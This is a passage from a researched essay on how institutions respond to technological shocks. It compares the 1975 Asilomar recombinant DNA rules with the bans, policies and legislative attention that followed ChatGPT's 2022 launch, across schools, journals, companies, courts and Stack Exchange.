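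About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They disagreed sharply about which experiments were dangerous. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits and outside regulation that might follow an accident, and Fredrickson says this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. Only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter.

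*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched precautions to estimated risk. At the lowest of four levels, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and not eat at work; at the highest, they needed air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Using weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory allowed them to continue some work that would otherwise have been too risky. A few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes, had to wait. The scientists were cautious because they knew too little about the risks, not because they had evidence of harm, and they recommended that the standards be strictest at the beginning.

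An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976, less than two years after the letter.

### Why the biologists' rules came quickly

NIH did not need a new law because it could attach conditions to its grants. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) explains that other federal agencies agreed to require the same of researchers they funded. There were few enough laboratories that Berg could choose the conference participants himself. The scientists also had a selfish reason to accept restrictions. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg, who later explained that they feared a public debate would lead to "crippling restrictions" on their field.

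The voluntary agreements would probably not have been enough. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson writes that they were "losing their hold" by the spring of 1976, which was one reason he refused to delay the guidelines for an environmental review.

Commercial pressure was weak but growing. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. In the race that followed to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new NIH rules. NIH had written them just before large sums of money were at stake. Unlike the cigarette makers in 1954, no company yet had sales to defend.

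### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control the research, but did not. Science for the People, an activist group he belonged to, sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

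Berg and Singer reply that the agenda was deliberately narrow because time was short and such uses were still speculative. This is a reasonable defence of a four-day meeting about laboratory safety, but a less convincing reason for leaving out the public, since people living near the laboratories would share the risks. Fredrickson conceded that the molecular biologists had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic.

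In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own three-month moratorium and later extended it for three more. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recounts that the council also asked a board of citizens to recommend a policy. The city then adopted rules that went beyond NIH's, according to the National Library of Medicine.

### Relaxing the rules

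The 1976 guidelines needed revision within six months, but NIH had not included a procedure for changing them, and they barely changed for two and a half years. Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments and included a procedure for further changes. NIH lowered the requirements again in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted most work with the standard strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. Two prominent scientists proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

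Berg and Singer report that by 1995 scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and that most of this work was unregulated. The early rules were probably stricter than necessary, and they slowed research. But their designers had meant them to change with the evidence, and they were eventually loosened, more easily than most laws passed after disasters can be.

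### Who could act and who resisted

Congress moved more slowly than NIH, although both faced the same fears in the same years. Fredrickson counts twelve bills to regulate the research in the 1977–78 Congress, some of which would have covered private companies. Two got through committee, but none reached a vote in either chamber. Scientists lobbied against them, and new evidence made the danger look smaller. Private companies therefore remained outside the binding rules, though most chose to comply. An accident might have changed the outcome, so the failed bills somewhat support the view that legislatures wait for shocks.

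The agencies regulating tobacco had a similar advantage over Congress, but the industry was a much stronger opponent. The FTC proposed its warnings within about a week of the 1964 report, and the industry then persuaded Congress to restrict the FTC's powers.

The reports of 1964 and 1974 were both planned announcements that drew wide attention. They show that regulation doesn't need a disaster, but they don't disprove the broader claim that institutions act mainly after shocks. The experts behind them differed greatly in their power to limit the danger. Terry's committee could only advise, and the cigarette companies had a strong financial reason to resist. Berg and his colleagues ran some of the laboratories they wanted to restrain, and NIH paid for much of the research. An expert warning can replace a disaster most easily when the experts, or someone who trusts them, can stop the activity.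 This condition also matters for the 2023 expert statement on AI.

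## ChatGPT's launch: free access or a better model?

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT on a website that anyone could use for free after signing up. Within weeks, people far outside the field were arguing about what AI would do to their jobs and schools, even though ChatGPT had not hurt anyone and no expert committee had issued a warning. OpenAI had presented the launch as a small step, so it is a good test of whether small technical steps can cause shocks.

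### What OpenAI released

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI (2022) built it from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year, and adapted it in three steps:

1. People wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them.
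2. People ranked several answers to the same message, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings.
3. OpenAI repeatedly adjusted the chatbot so that its answers scored higher with the second model.

OpenAI tuned ChatGPT on human feedback, as it had already done with InstructGPT, a family of models that follow written instructions. It sold those models to software developers, who paid by the amount of text they sent and received. One GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-002, had been on sale since March. Another, text-davinci-003, came out two days before ChatGPT, and VentureBeat (2022) reported that OpenAI had tuned it on human feedback too. Few people outside the field could have known how similar these models were to ChatGPT, because OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5 (AIwire, 2022).

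### Scores against the models already on sale

*Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with the two paid models. The scores below are the percentages of correct answers each model gave without worked examples.

| Task | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems, answered directly | 12.5 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
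| The same problems, reasoning step by step | 40.7 | 59.5 | 78.9 |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6 | 74.9 | 73.7 |
| Choosing the likelier cause or effect | 74.0 | 93.0 | 78.0 |
| Working out whether a coin is still heads up | 53.8 | 49.0 | 21.8 |

ChatGPT was much better at arithmetic and did better in a dialogue test, but it was often worse at commonsense and logical reasoning. In the coin task, it scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. The maths gain is large for a developer who had used text-davinci-002 since March. However, a GPT-3.5 model built for programming had already reached 63.1% on the same problems when researchers gave it worked examples, so a skilled user could get much of the improvement without ChatGPT.

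Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, found even less difference. They used 21 datasets to test nine kinds of language understanding, and judged ChatGPT's model and text-davinci-003 comparable on most of them. In judging opinions in laptop reviews, for example, ChatGPT's model scored 85.6% and text-davinci-003 scored 83.8%. ChatGPT's model did worse at reading comprehension, labelling parts of speech and identifying relationships between named things. The researchers suggest it may have been smaller.

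Both teams tested gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI began selling in March 2023, rather than the exact version of ChatGPT available on launch day. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT that January to improve its mathematics, so some of the arithmetic gain may have come after the public reaction began.

### Low expectations inside OpenAI

Work on the chatbot began in early 2022. According to Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, the first outside testers were lukewarm because they did not know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then turned to chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the data to train them and went back to the general one almost as a last resort. Greg Brockman, the company's president, later told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in a blog post by Willison, 2025). The night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, asked the model ten hard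 questions and found only about five of the answers acceptable, according to the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025).

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes, and many colleagues, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Brockman announced a million users within five days.

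Three of ChatGPT's developers described their surprise in interviews that MIT Technology Review published on 3 March 2023. John Schulman had expected the chatbot to be intuitive and gain a following, but not to become mainstream. Jan Leike called the response overwhelming and said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. Sandhini Agarwal said that people who work on the models all the time "forget how surprising they can be for the outside world".

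Agarwal's remark complicates the evidence, because the staff's low expectations may not mean that the model was a small advance. They had also been using its much stronger successor, GPT-4, which finished training in August. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman says that after getting used to GPT-4 they no longer thought GPT-3.5 was very good. OpenAI's staff had experienced gradual exposure and the public had not, which may be why the same model bored the staff and amazed the public.

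### Four possible causes

The reaction to ChatGPT might have come from free access, the chat interface, tuning on human feedback, or raw capability (what the underlying model can do for a skilled user). Several earlier systems lacked at least one of these.

| System | Free and open | Chat | Tuned on human feedback | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | No | No | No | Excitement among developers |
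| LaMDA (Google, 2021) | No | Yes | Yes | Headlines about one engineer's claims |
| Image generators (2022) | Mostly | No | No | Millions of users |
| Galactica (Meta, November 2022) | Yes | No | No | Criticism, then withdrawal |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, November 2022) | Trial credit only | No | Yes | Little outside the field |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, November 2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | A million users in five days |

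OpenAI released text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT within the same week, which is the closest thing to an experiment on this question. The two models had roughly the same capability and similar tuning, but text-davinci-003 had no chat interface and cost money beyond a small trial. Only ChatGPT caused a shock, which is strong evidence that access and the interface made the difference, although ChatGPT may have taken attention that text-davinci-003 would otherwise have received.

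The effects of free access and the chat interface are harder to separate, because OpenAI introduced them together. Altman told Stratechery that developers had been trying to chat with the earlier models on a test page, which suggests that people already wanted a chatbot. Chat also makes a model easier to use, because a person who gets a poor answer can ask again.

GPT-3 lacked three of the four features, and its commercial success was limited. Altman says copywriting was the only use on which customers built a real business. Free access would probably not have been enough to make GPT-3 popular, because it was awkward to use. Ye and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 often failed to produce a usable answer when they removed just the word "Answer" from the end of a prompt.

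LaMDA was a chatbot that Google announced in 2021 but did not open to the public. In June 2022 one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, claimed that it was sentient, and newspapers around the world covered the story. But LaMDA was weaker than ChatGPT, at least on standard tests, so it cannot show what access alone would have achieved. It solved 14.3% of the school maths problems even with worked examples, according to figures that Qin and colleagues reproduce. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) compares text-davinci-003 with LaMDA's underlying model, before Google had tuned it for dialogue. On one reading-comprehension test without examples, text-davinci-003 scored 78 and LaMDA's model scored 23.

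Meta opened a free demonstration of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, two weeks before ChatGPT's launch. It withdrew the demonstration after three days, after users showed that Galactica invented research and produced offensive text. ChatGPT had similar faults. On its first day, a user got it to write a factual-sounding piece on the health benefits of crushed glass, and the AI critic Gary Marcus immediately compared ChatGPT to Galactica. But Meta had offered Galactica as an aid to science, where invented facts do more damage, and ChatGPT was a general assistant. OpenAI had also warned users that ChatGPT made things up, and had tuned it to refuse many harmful requests.

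Galactica shows that free access is not enough for mass adoption, and BlenderBot 3 suggests that adding a chat interface is not enough either. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the US public for free in August 2022. Journalists wrote about its strange remarks, and it never gained a mass following. A chatbot apparently also has to be good enough that people keep using it.

The image generators are the best evidence against the importance of chat and tuning. DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion turned written descriptions into pictures, and by the autumn of 2022 anyone could use them cheaply or for free. They attracted millions of people, and according to Forbes, their popularity encouraged OpenAI to release ChatGPT. But they drew less attention than ChatGPT did. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) suggest three reasons for the difference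 between DALL·E and ChatGPT: more jobs involve writing than drawing, AI text is harder to tell from human work, and Microsoft's backing gave ChatGPT legitimacy. The last reason cannot explain the attention ChatGPT received in its first weeks, because Microsoft did not announce its larger investment until January 2023.

The comparisons suggest that the model, free access and the chat interface all mattered. A model had to be capable and easy to instruct before a mass audience would want it, and OpenAI was already selling products that largely met those conditions. Free access and chat then let the public discover several years of progress at once.

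### How many people used it

OpenAI's own figure of a million users in five days counts everyone who tried ChatGPT, whether or not they kept using it.

The more famous figure, 100 million users in two months, is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS that Reuters reported on 1 February 2023. The analysts used data from Similarweb, which infers website traffic from samples and put ChatGPT's visitors at about 13 million a day in January. Someone who visits a site on a phone and a laptop may count as two visitors. OpenAI had not published a figure that could confirm the estimate.

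Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023), published in the February–March issue, estimated only "5 million-plus" users. The twentyfold gap between the two estimates is too large to ignore, though they may refer to different dates and define a user differently. Even the lower estimate is 50 times the highest guess in the employees' betting pool, so we can call the launch a shock without relying on the 100 million figure.

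### Who discussed it, and when

Rauchfleisch and colleagues treat ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event for public discussion, using the term more loosely than Birkland, whose focusing events involve harm. They collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users between the launch and 1 February 2023. They used a later OpenAI model to classify each tweet as positive, neutral or negative and to infer users' countries and occupations from their profiles. People checked a sample and found that the model had classified the attitude of 87% of the tweets correctly. The model could identify an occupation for only about half a million users.

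About 51% of the tweets were neutral and 31% positive. People whose jobs involve programming joined the discussion early, while those whose jobs depend on writing joined later and were less positive. For example, many writers and artists reacted angrily in December to a man who said he had published a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Users in more individualistic countries joined earlier but were more negative.

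The discussion became more critical over time, which the researchers attribute mainly to sceptics joining rather than enthusiasts changing their minds. They found that people who joined later had a less positive average attitude, which fits this explanation, but a single average for each person cannot show whether early users changed their views.

The timing suggests that the shock kept spreading after launch day. About 20% of the users joined in the first 12 days, which were about 19% of the period studied, so new users joined about as fast, on average, in the later weeks as at the start. The number of tweets fell in mid-December and rose again in January, amid news of Microsoft's investment and a paid version of ChatGPT.

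The study cannot measure how much the launch raised the salience of AI as a whole. The researchers collected only tweets that named ChatGPT, so they had no earlier period or placebo date for comparison. They also describe the launch as "carefully staged" to create a spectacle, but the employees' accounts and the website's repeated crashes suggest it was improvised. Kahn notes that OpenAI was raising money at the time, which would have given it a reason to seek publicity. The company said the timing was a coincidence.

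### Why access is not the whole explanation

Standard tests probably understate the value of tuning. Most consist of questions with one correct answer, while people wanted help with emails, code and homework. In OpenAI's earlier research on InstructGPT, human judges preferred the answers of a small tuned model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The ChatGPT announcement compared the responses of InstructGPT and ChatGPT to a user who asked about Christopher Columbus coming to America in 2015. InstructGPT gave a cheerful account of the visit, while ChatGPT replied that Columbus had died in 1506. OpenAI chose the example to show its product at its best, but ordinary users would notice the improvement it illustrates.

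A much larger technical change came on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Altman has confirmed that Microsoft's new Bing search engine was already using it in February. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom 10%. Researchers later disputed the top-10% ranking, but not that GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. A school that banned ChatGPT in December was reacting to GPT-3.5 and easy access, but a government that acted in April may also have been reacting to GPT-4.

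### A release designed to be gradual

OpenAI originally planned to launch its chatbot with GPT-4. Altman told Stratechery that he and some colleagues came to think that releasing the chat interface and GPT-4 together would make people who had seen neither feel that the machine had passed the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. They therefore released the chat interface with a weaker model before GPT-4. In its announcement, OpenAI called ChatGPT the latest step in its "iterative deployment", and employees called it a "low-key research preview".

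Altman believes that launching ChatGPT with GPT-4 would have caused an even bigger sensation, so releasing ChatGPT first may have softened the shock. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI had expected to attract less notice than GPT-4, still caused the largest public shock that AI had yet produced. According to the host of the OpenAI Podcast, Altman said at the company's Christmas party a few weeks later that the excitement would die down.

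## Schools, journals, companies and courts after ChatGPT

On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT launched, the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow banned answers written with the chatbot. Over the next six months, school districts, scientific journals, companies and judges made their own rules. None of them needed a legislature's consent, so their dates indicate how fast institutions can respond to a shock when they face few obstacles.

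| Organisation | Response | Date | Days after launch | Immediate trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Temporary ban on ChatGPT answers | 5 December 2022 | 5 | Thousands of generated answers |
| Los Angeles schools | Block on school networks | 12 December 2022 | 12 | The launch |
| Google | Internal emergency | Reported 21 December 2022 | 21 | A competitor's product |
| New York City schools | Block on school devices and networks | 3 January 2023 | 34 | The launch and fear of cheating |
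| *Nature* | No AI authors; AI use to be disclosed | 24 January 2023 | 55 | Papers naming ChatGPT as an author |
| *Science* | No AI authors and no AI text | 26 January 2023 | 57 | Papers naming ChatGPT as an author |
| JPMorgan | Restriction on staff use | Reported 22 February 2023 | 84 | The launch; no incident |
| Samsung | Ban on company devices | 1 May 2023 | 152 | Leaked company code |
| Judge Brantley Starr, Texas | Certificate for court filings | By 31 May 2023 | 182 | Invented case citations |

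### What set off each response

According to Spiria's *ChatGPT temporarily banned on Stack Overflow* (2022), users had posted thousands of generated answers on the site that looked right but were wrong on close inspection. The moderators thought ChatGPT was seldom correct, and ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* quotes their view that its answers were "substantially harmful" to people looking for solutions. Because users could generate answers in seconds and checking them took expertise, the moderators decided to penalise users who posted generated answers instead of judging each post. The penalties applied even if the posts "would otherwise be acceptable", according to the moderators' announcement.

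*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) found AI-generated text, and discussion of it, across Stack Exchange at least a month before ChatGPT's launch. Stack Exchange is a network of nearly 180 question-and-answer sites, including Stack Overflow. None of them announced a ban until the amount of generated text surged. This fits premise 1, that institutions act mainly after shocks, but the moderators were responding to a sudden increase in their workload from bad answers as well as to the news. Publicity alone might not have led them to act.

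New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT before it had much experience of the problem. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that ChatGPT "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills". The block was easy to impose, because the department added ChatGPT to a list of restricted websites that already included Netflix, Roblox and YouTube, according to Education Week (2023). Pupils could still use ChatGPT on their own phones and at home.

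*Nature* and *Science* ruled out ChatGPT as an author after several papers and preprints had listed it as one, arguing that an author must be able to take responsibility for the work, which a program cannot do. *Nature* let researchers use AI tools if they disclosed it in the paper, while *Science* barred any text from ChatGPT, arguing that researchers already had to certify that their work was original.

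JPMorgan described its restriction as part of its normal controls on outside software and said no incident had prompted it. Like the New York school officials and the journal editors, the bank applied an existing rule or procedure to a new product. Mahoney and Thelen call this conversion, and it helps explain why these institutions responded so quickly, since none of them had to design a new system first.

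Samsung's semiconductor division began allowing ChatGPT in March 2023, and within about three weeks employees had pasted confidential material into it, including source code. Samsung then restricted its use. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites the leak as the reason. Samsung is the clearest case here of everyday exposure leading to a rule, although it took a harmful leak to prompt that rule.

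Google responded to ChatGPT by becoming less cautious. The *New York Times* reported on 21 December that Google's managers had declared a "code red", a phrase that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later played down. In January the newspaper described a Google presentation that proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept when releasing AI and to speed up its review process. Google had kept its LaMDA language model from the public since 2021, but it announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch. The argument that smooth releases lose useful shocks assumes that shocks make institutions more careful, but a competitor's success gave Google a reason to be less careful.

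### Invented cases and the first court orders

The courts acted last. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca, and the resulting brief cited six cases that did not exist, according to Legal Dive. On 4 May 2023, Judge Kevin Castel ordered the lawyers to explain why he should not punish them. The *New York Times* made the story famous on 27 May, and Castel fined the lawyers $5,000 in June.

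By 31 May Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, had published a new requirement on his court web page. Lawyers appearing before him had to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. The National Law Review dates the order to 2 June, but the law firm Akin Gump summarised it on 31 May in *Federal Courtrooms Start Mandating Disclosure Regarding the Use of AI* (2023). Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, issued a similar order around the same time.

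The Avianca case did not give Starr the idea for his order, although the dates suggest that he responded to it within four days. He told Reuters that he had begun drafting the rule at a judicial conference where speakers demonstrated how chatbots invented cases. The order was therefore already in preparation, if only briefly, when the Avianca story appeared. The case may still have hurried him or persuaded him that the danger was real. He also considered a complete ban but decided against it after talking to the law professor Eugene Volokh and others.

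### One decision-maker or a committee

Starr comes last in the table, even though a judge can set requirements for his own courtroom without asking anyone. He could act easily once he had seen the problem, but for six months he apparently saw no reason to. Samsung's managers also had full control over company devices and issued their ban only after the leak. Counting days from the launch therefore includes both the time ChatGPT took to cause trouble in an organisation and the time the organisation then took to decide.

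The effect of deciding by committee is clearer among the courts. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate much like Starr's in November 2023, almost a year after the launch. After inviting comments, it decided in June 2024 not to adopt the rule and reminded lawyers that existing rules already made them responsible for the accuracy of their filings. Starr had needed a few weeks at most. But the Fifth Circuit was also deciding for every lawyer who appeared before it, so some of its caution may have come from how many lawyers the rule would cover rather than how many people were involved in the decision.

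Stack Overflow's moderators imposed their ban first and asked for the community's views afterwards. On other Stack Exchange sites, users had to reach a consensus before the site could display an official position on AI content, according to the network's *Proposed changes to Help Center articles*. Ma and colleagues count 18 sites that had announced bans by April 2023, about a tenth of the network. Other online communities stalled earlier in the process. In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a discussion on a Python users' forum, a participant who had drafted a policy reports that others urged him to wait, partly because some members opposed any use of language models.

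Organisations also copied one another. In *180 Degree Turn*, Klein (2023) credits New York's block on ChatGPT with spurring other school districts to do the same. Where this happened, ChatGPT's launch caused the later bans only indirectly, because organisations were following a prominent one that they trusted or did not want to be seen lagging behind.

### Most organisations had no policy

The responses in the table are famous partly because they were early, so they make institutions in general seem quicker to react than they were. Surveys give a better idea of the usual pace. In May 2023 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, asked more than 450 schools and universities whether they had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI. Fewer than 10% did (13% of universities and 7% of schools).

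Companies were only a little quicker. In an April 2023 McKinsey survey of 1,684 people in business, 21% of those whose organisations used AI said there was a policy on how employees could use generative AI at work. BlackBerry reported that summer that 75% of 2,000 IT decision-makers worked for organisations that were "implementing or considering" bans. The two results are compatible, since a company that is considering a ban has not yet adopted one. BlackBerry also sells security software, so it had a commercial interest in such controls being popular.

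Policies became more common over the next two years. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, found that 10% of more than 2,300 respondents in 2023 worked for an organisation with a formal, comprehensive policy on generative AI. In 2025, when it asked roughly 3,000 people about AI policies, the figure was 28%. In a 2024 study by EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, 23% of more than 900 respondents said their institution had an acceptable-use policy covering AI. A year later, 39% of nearly 800 did.

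The percentages are rough because respondents changed from year to year and organisations that care about AI may be more likely to answer. Still, most of the institutions that had a policy by 2025 did not have one in the first half of 2023, which fits poorly with the idea that an institution either acts within weeks of a shock or misses its chance. The shock may have prompted them to start work on a policy, or staff and students may have kept using the tools until a policy became hard to avoid. The survey data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

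### What became of the early bans

New York City began to reconsider its block within about a month. City & State's *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023) reports that by February David Banks, the schools chancellor, was looking for "guardrails" to let pupils learn with ChatGPT without cheating. On 18 May, 135 days after the block began, he announced the reversal in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*. He conceded that "knee-jerk fear" had led the department to overlook the technology's potential, and that pupils would need to understand it in their working lives. In October the city announced an Artificial Intelligence Policy Lab to guide its schools.

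Altman's worry about institutions deciding in a rush describes this episode fairly well. But the block, if it was a mistake, did little harm. It covered only the department's own devices and networks, and officials had time to hear from teachers while it was in force. They could also lift it as easily as they had imposed it, whereas a hasty statute would have been much harder to undo.

In November 2023, less than ten months after banning AI, *Science* began allowing authors to use it in preparing a paper if they disclosed how. This brought the journal close to *Nature*'s original position. Both journals kept the rule that AI cannot be an author. JPMorgan also changed course, and in 2024 it gave tens of thousands of employees an in-house assistant that ran on OpenAI's models. The bank could then control where its data went, which it could not do with an outside chatbot.

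Stack Overflow's "temporary" ban lasted longest, although the company and its volunteer moderators soon disagreed about enforcement. In late May 2023 the company sharply limited the moderators' power to remove suspected AI answers, because it believed they were wrongly accusing human authors and that detection software was unreliable. Many moderators went on strike in June. The company later rescinded its policy on detectors, which the Stack Exchange announcement called "obviously flawed", and replaced it with an interim one. Stack Overflow had adopted the ban in five days, but the company and the moderators did not agree on how to enforce it until August.

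Some evidence suggests that bans by sites on the network worked. Ma and colleagues ran detection software on about 230,000 answers posted between the launch and 8 April 2023, and it flagged 3.6% of them as AI-written. Sites with and without bans had similar rates beforehand, but afterwards the rate fell sharply on sites with bans and rose slightly on the others. However, the software can misclassify answers, and users had a reason to disguise AI-written text to avoid a penalty.

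A second method suggests that plenty of AI text got through. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) tracks words that language models overuse, such as "ensure", "essential" and "furthermore". Across 170 sites, their frequency in 2023 was about 14% above the earlier trend. It was about 29% above the trend on the third of sites where users had edited answers least often before ChatGPT's launch, and did not change on the third where they had edited most often. The data don't show whether people on the heavily edited sites used AI less or whether editing removed the signs of it.

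Ma and colleagues studied the bans' side effects by comparing changes in activity on 15 sites that had bans with changes on 85 similar sites that did not. After a ban, users asked about 13% more questions, but the share of questions that received a satisfactory answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from an average of about 16%. Both effects appeared only on sites outside science and technology. The researchers think people asked more because they valued human answers, and that those answers took longer to write.

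*Unraveling the Impact* reports that questions and answers on Stack Overflow both fell after the ban, compared with a programming forum on Reddit, while the remaining answers received more upvotes. It is hard to know how much of the fall the ban caused, because ChatGPT also gave programmers another place to ask questions. The ban came so soon after ChatGPT's launch that there is almost no period in which to observe ChatGPT's effect alone.

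The ban was still in place when Stack Exchange began testing an AI answer tool on three of its smaller sites. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* explains that experienced users must edit and approve each generated answer before the public sees it. By then the ban covered far less activity. Users asked more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow in early 2014, but only 3,862 in December 2025, according to Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall*. CNews' *Самый главный сайт для программистов при смерти после 19 лет процветания* (2026) reports 808 for October 2026 as of publication. AI was probably the main cause of the recent decline, though CNews dates the fall from 2021, before ChatGPT, and Techzine also blames hostile moderation.

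Moderators adopted the ban quickly, enforced it and never repealed it, so by the usual measures it is a success. Meanwhile, in an example of what Mahoney and Thelen call drift, programmers took their questions directly to AI systems, where the site's rules do not apply.

### Privacy policies at the AI companies

Companies that sell language models revise their privacy policies often and leave a public record of each version, so researchers can compare many small responses with many events. Tao and colleagues collected 74 past versions of policies and 115 related documents from 11 providers in five countries, up to August 2025. They matched each sentence in a new version with the most similar sentence in the old one and recorded whether the company had added, changed or deleted it. They found 3,463 edits, sorted them by subject and compared them with a timeline of 18 product releases and regulatory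 actions.

Few events coincided with policy changes at several companies at once. Companies mostly revised their policies when they launched their own products. When Mistral, a French developer, released products in December 2023, it replaced a statement that it did not collect private or customer data with a description of the data it collected. Regulators usually affected only the company they were investigating, and after a delay. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had no visible effect on the American companies' policies, perhaps because it was addressed mainly to federal agencies.

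Even the effect of ChatGPT's launch is hard to identify in the record. OpenAI did not update its policy until 14 March 2023, 104 days after the launch, when it added user-submitted text and files to the list of data it collects. Tao and colleagues suggest that the update was connected to ChatGPT. But OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day, so the update may have been made partly to prepare for that product.

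The researchers claim only that edits and events coincided, and they did not test placebo dates. OpenAI published 22 versions of its policy between February 2021 and June 2025, about one every two and a half months, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, revised its policy about as often. Almost any date would therefore fall within three months of an update. xAI added a section for European users nearly three months after the Irish data regulator took X, xAI's sister firm, to court, but with updates this frequent, the timing is weak evidence that the case prompted the addition.

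The wording of the edits is more informative. The xAI section identified who was responsible for Europeans' data and gave the legal basis for using it, both of which a European regulator would ask about. OpenAI added an explanation of its legal basis and notices about model training and children's consent a month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over alleged breaches of privacy law.

Some policy wording spread without any triggering event that the researchers could identify. Anthropic's March 2023 policy described how the company used feedback such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and xAI and Alibaba later published very similar passages. Such copying could gradually spread a rule through an industry, even if only the first company to write it was responding to a shock.

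## Legislatures and regulators after ChatGPT

A legislature needs a majority and usually months of committee work, so it could not respond to ChatGPT as fast as a school district or a judge. A regulator can act alone, but only under powers a legislature has already given it. Governments in Europe, China and several American states had begun writing AI rules before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so the date of a rule's first draft is better evidence of what prompted it than how soon the rule followed the launch.

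### Attention in parliaments, town halls and newspapers

In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Software grouped the material on AI into topics, and two people independently sorted these into themes, according to *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025). Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four legislatures after ChatGPT's launch, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. American politicians emphasised defence, Singapore's talked about innovation and the workforce, and the Swiss said relatively little about it.

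The four legislatures had such different priorities that a rise in all of them suggests a shared cause. ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, but GPT-4 and the public warnings of 2023 also reached all four. The European Parliament is a special case because its members were due to debate the EU's AI Act in 2023 and 2024 regardless of what OpenAI released.

More discussion of AI after ChatGPT's launch did not necessarily bring new ideas. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the European Parliament's documents on AI from 2020 to 2024 and found that the underlying narratives, such as the belief that governments can control AI through coordinated rules, hardly changed after the launch. CAIS, a German centre for internet research, summarises their study in *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

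In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and cities in May and June 2022, which happened to be about six months before ChatGPT's launch. They asked another 504 officials the same questions a year later.

| "AI should be regulated by the government" | Agreed in 2022 | Agreed in 2023 |
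|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

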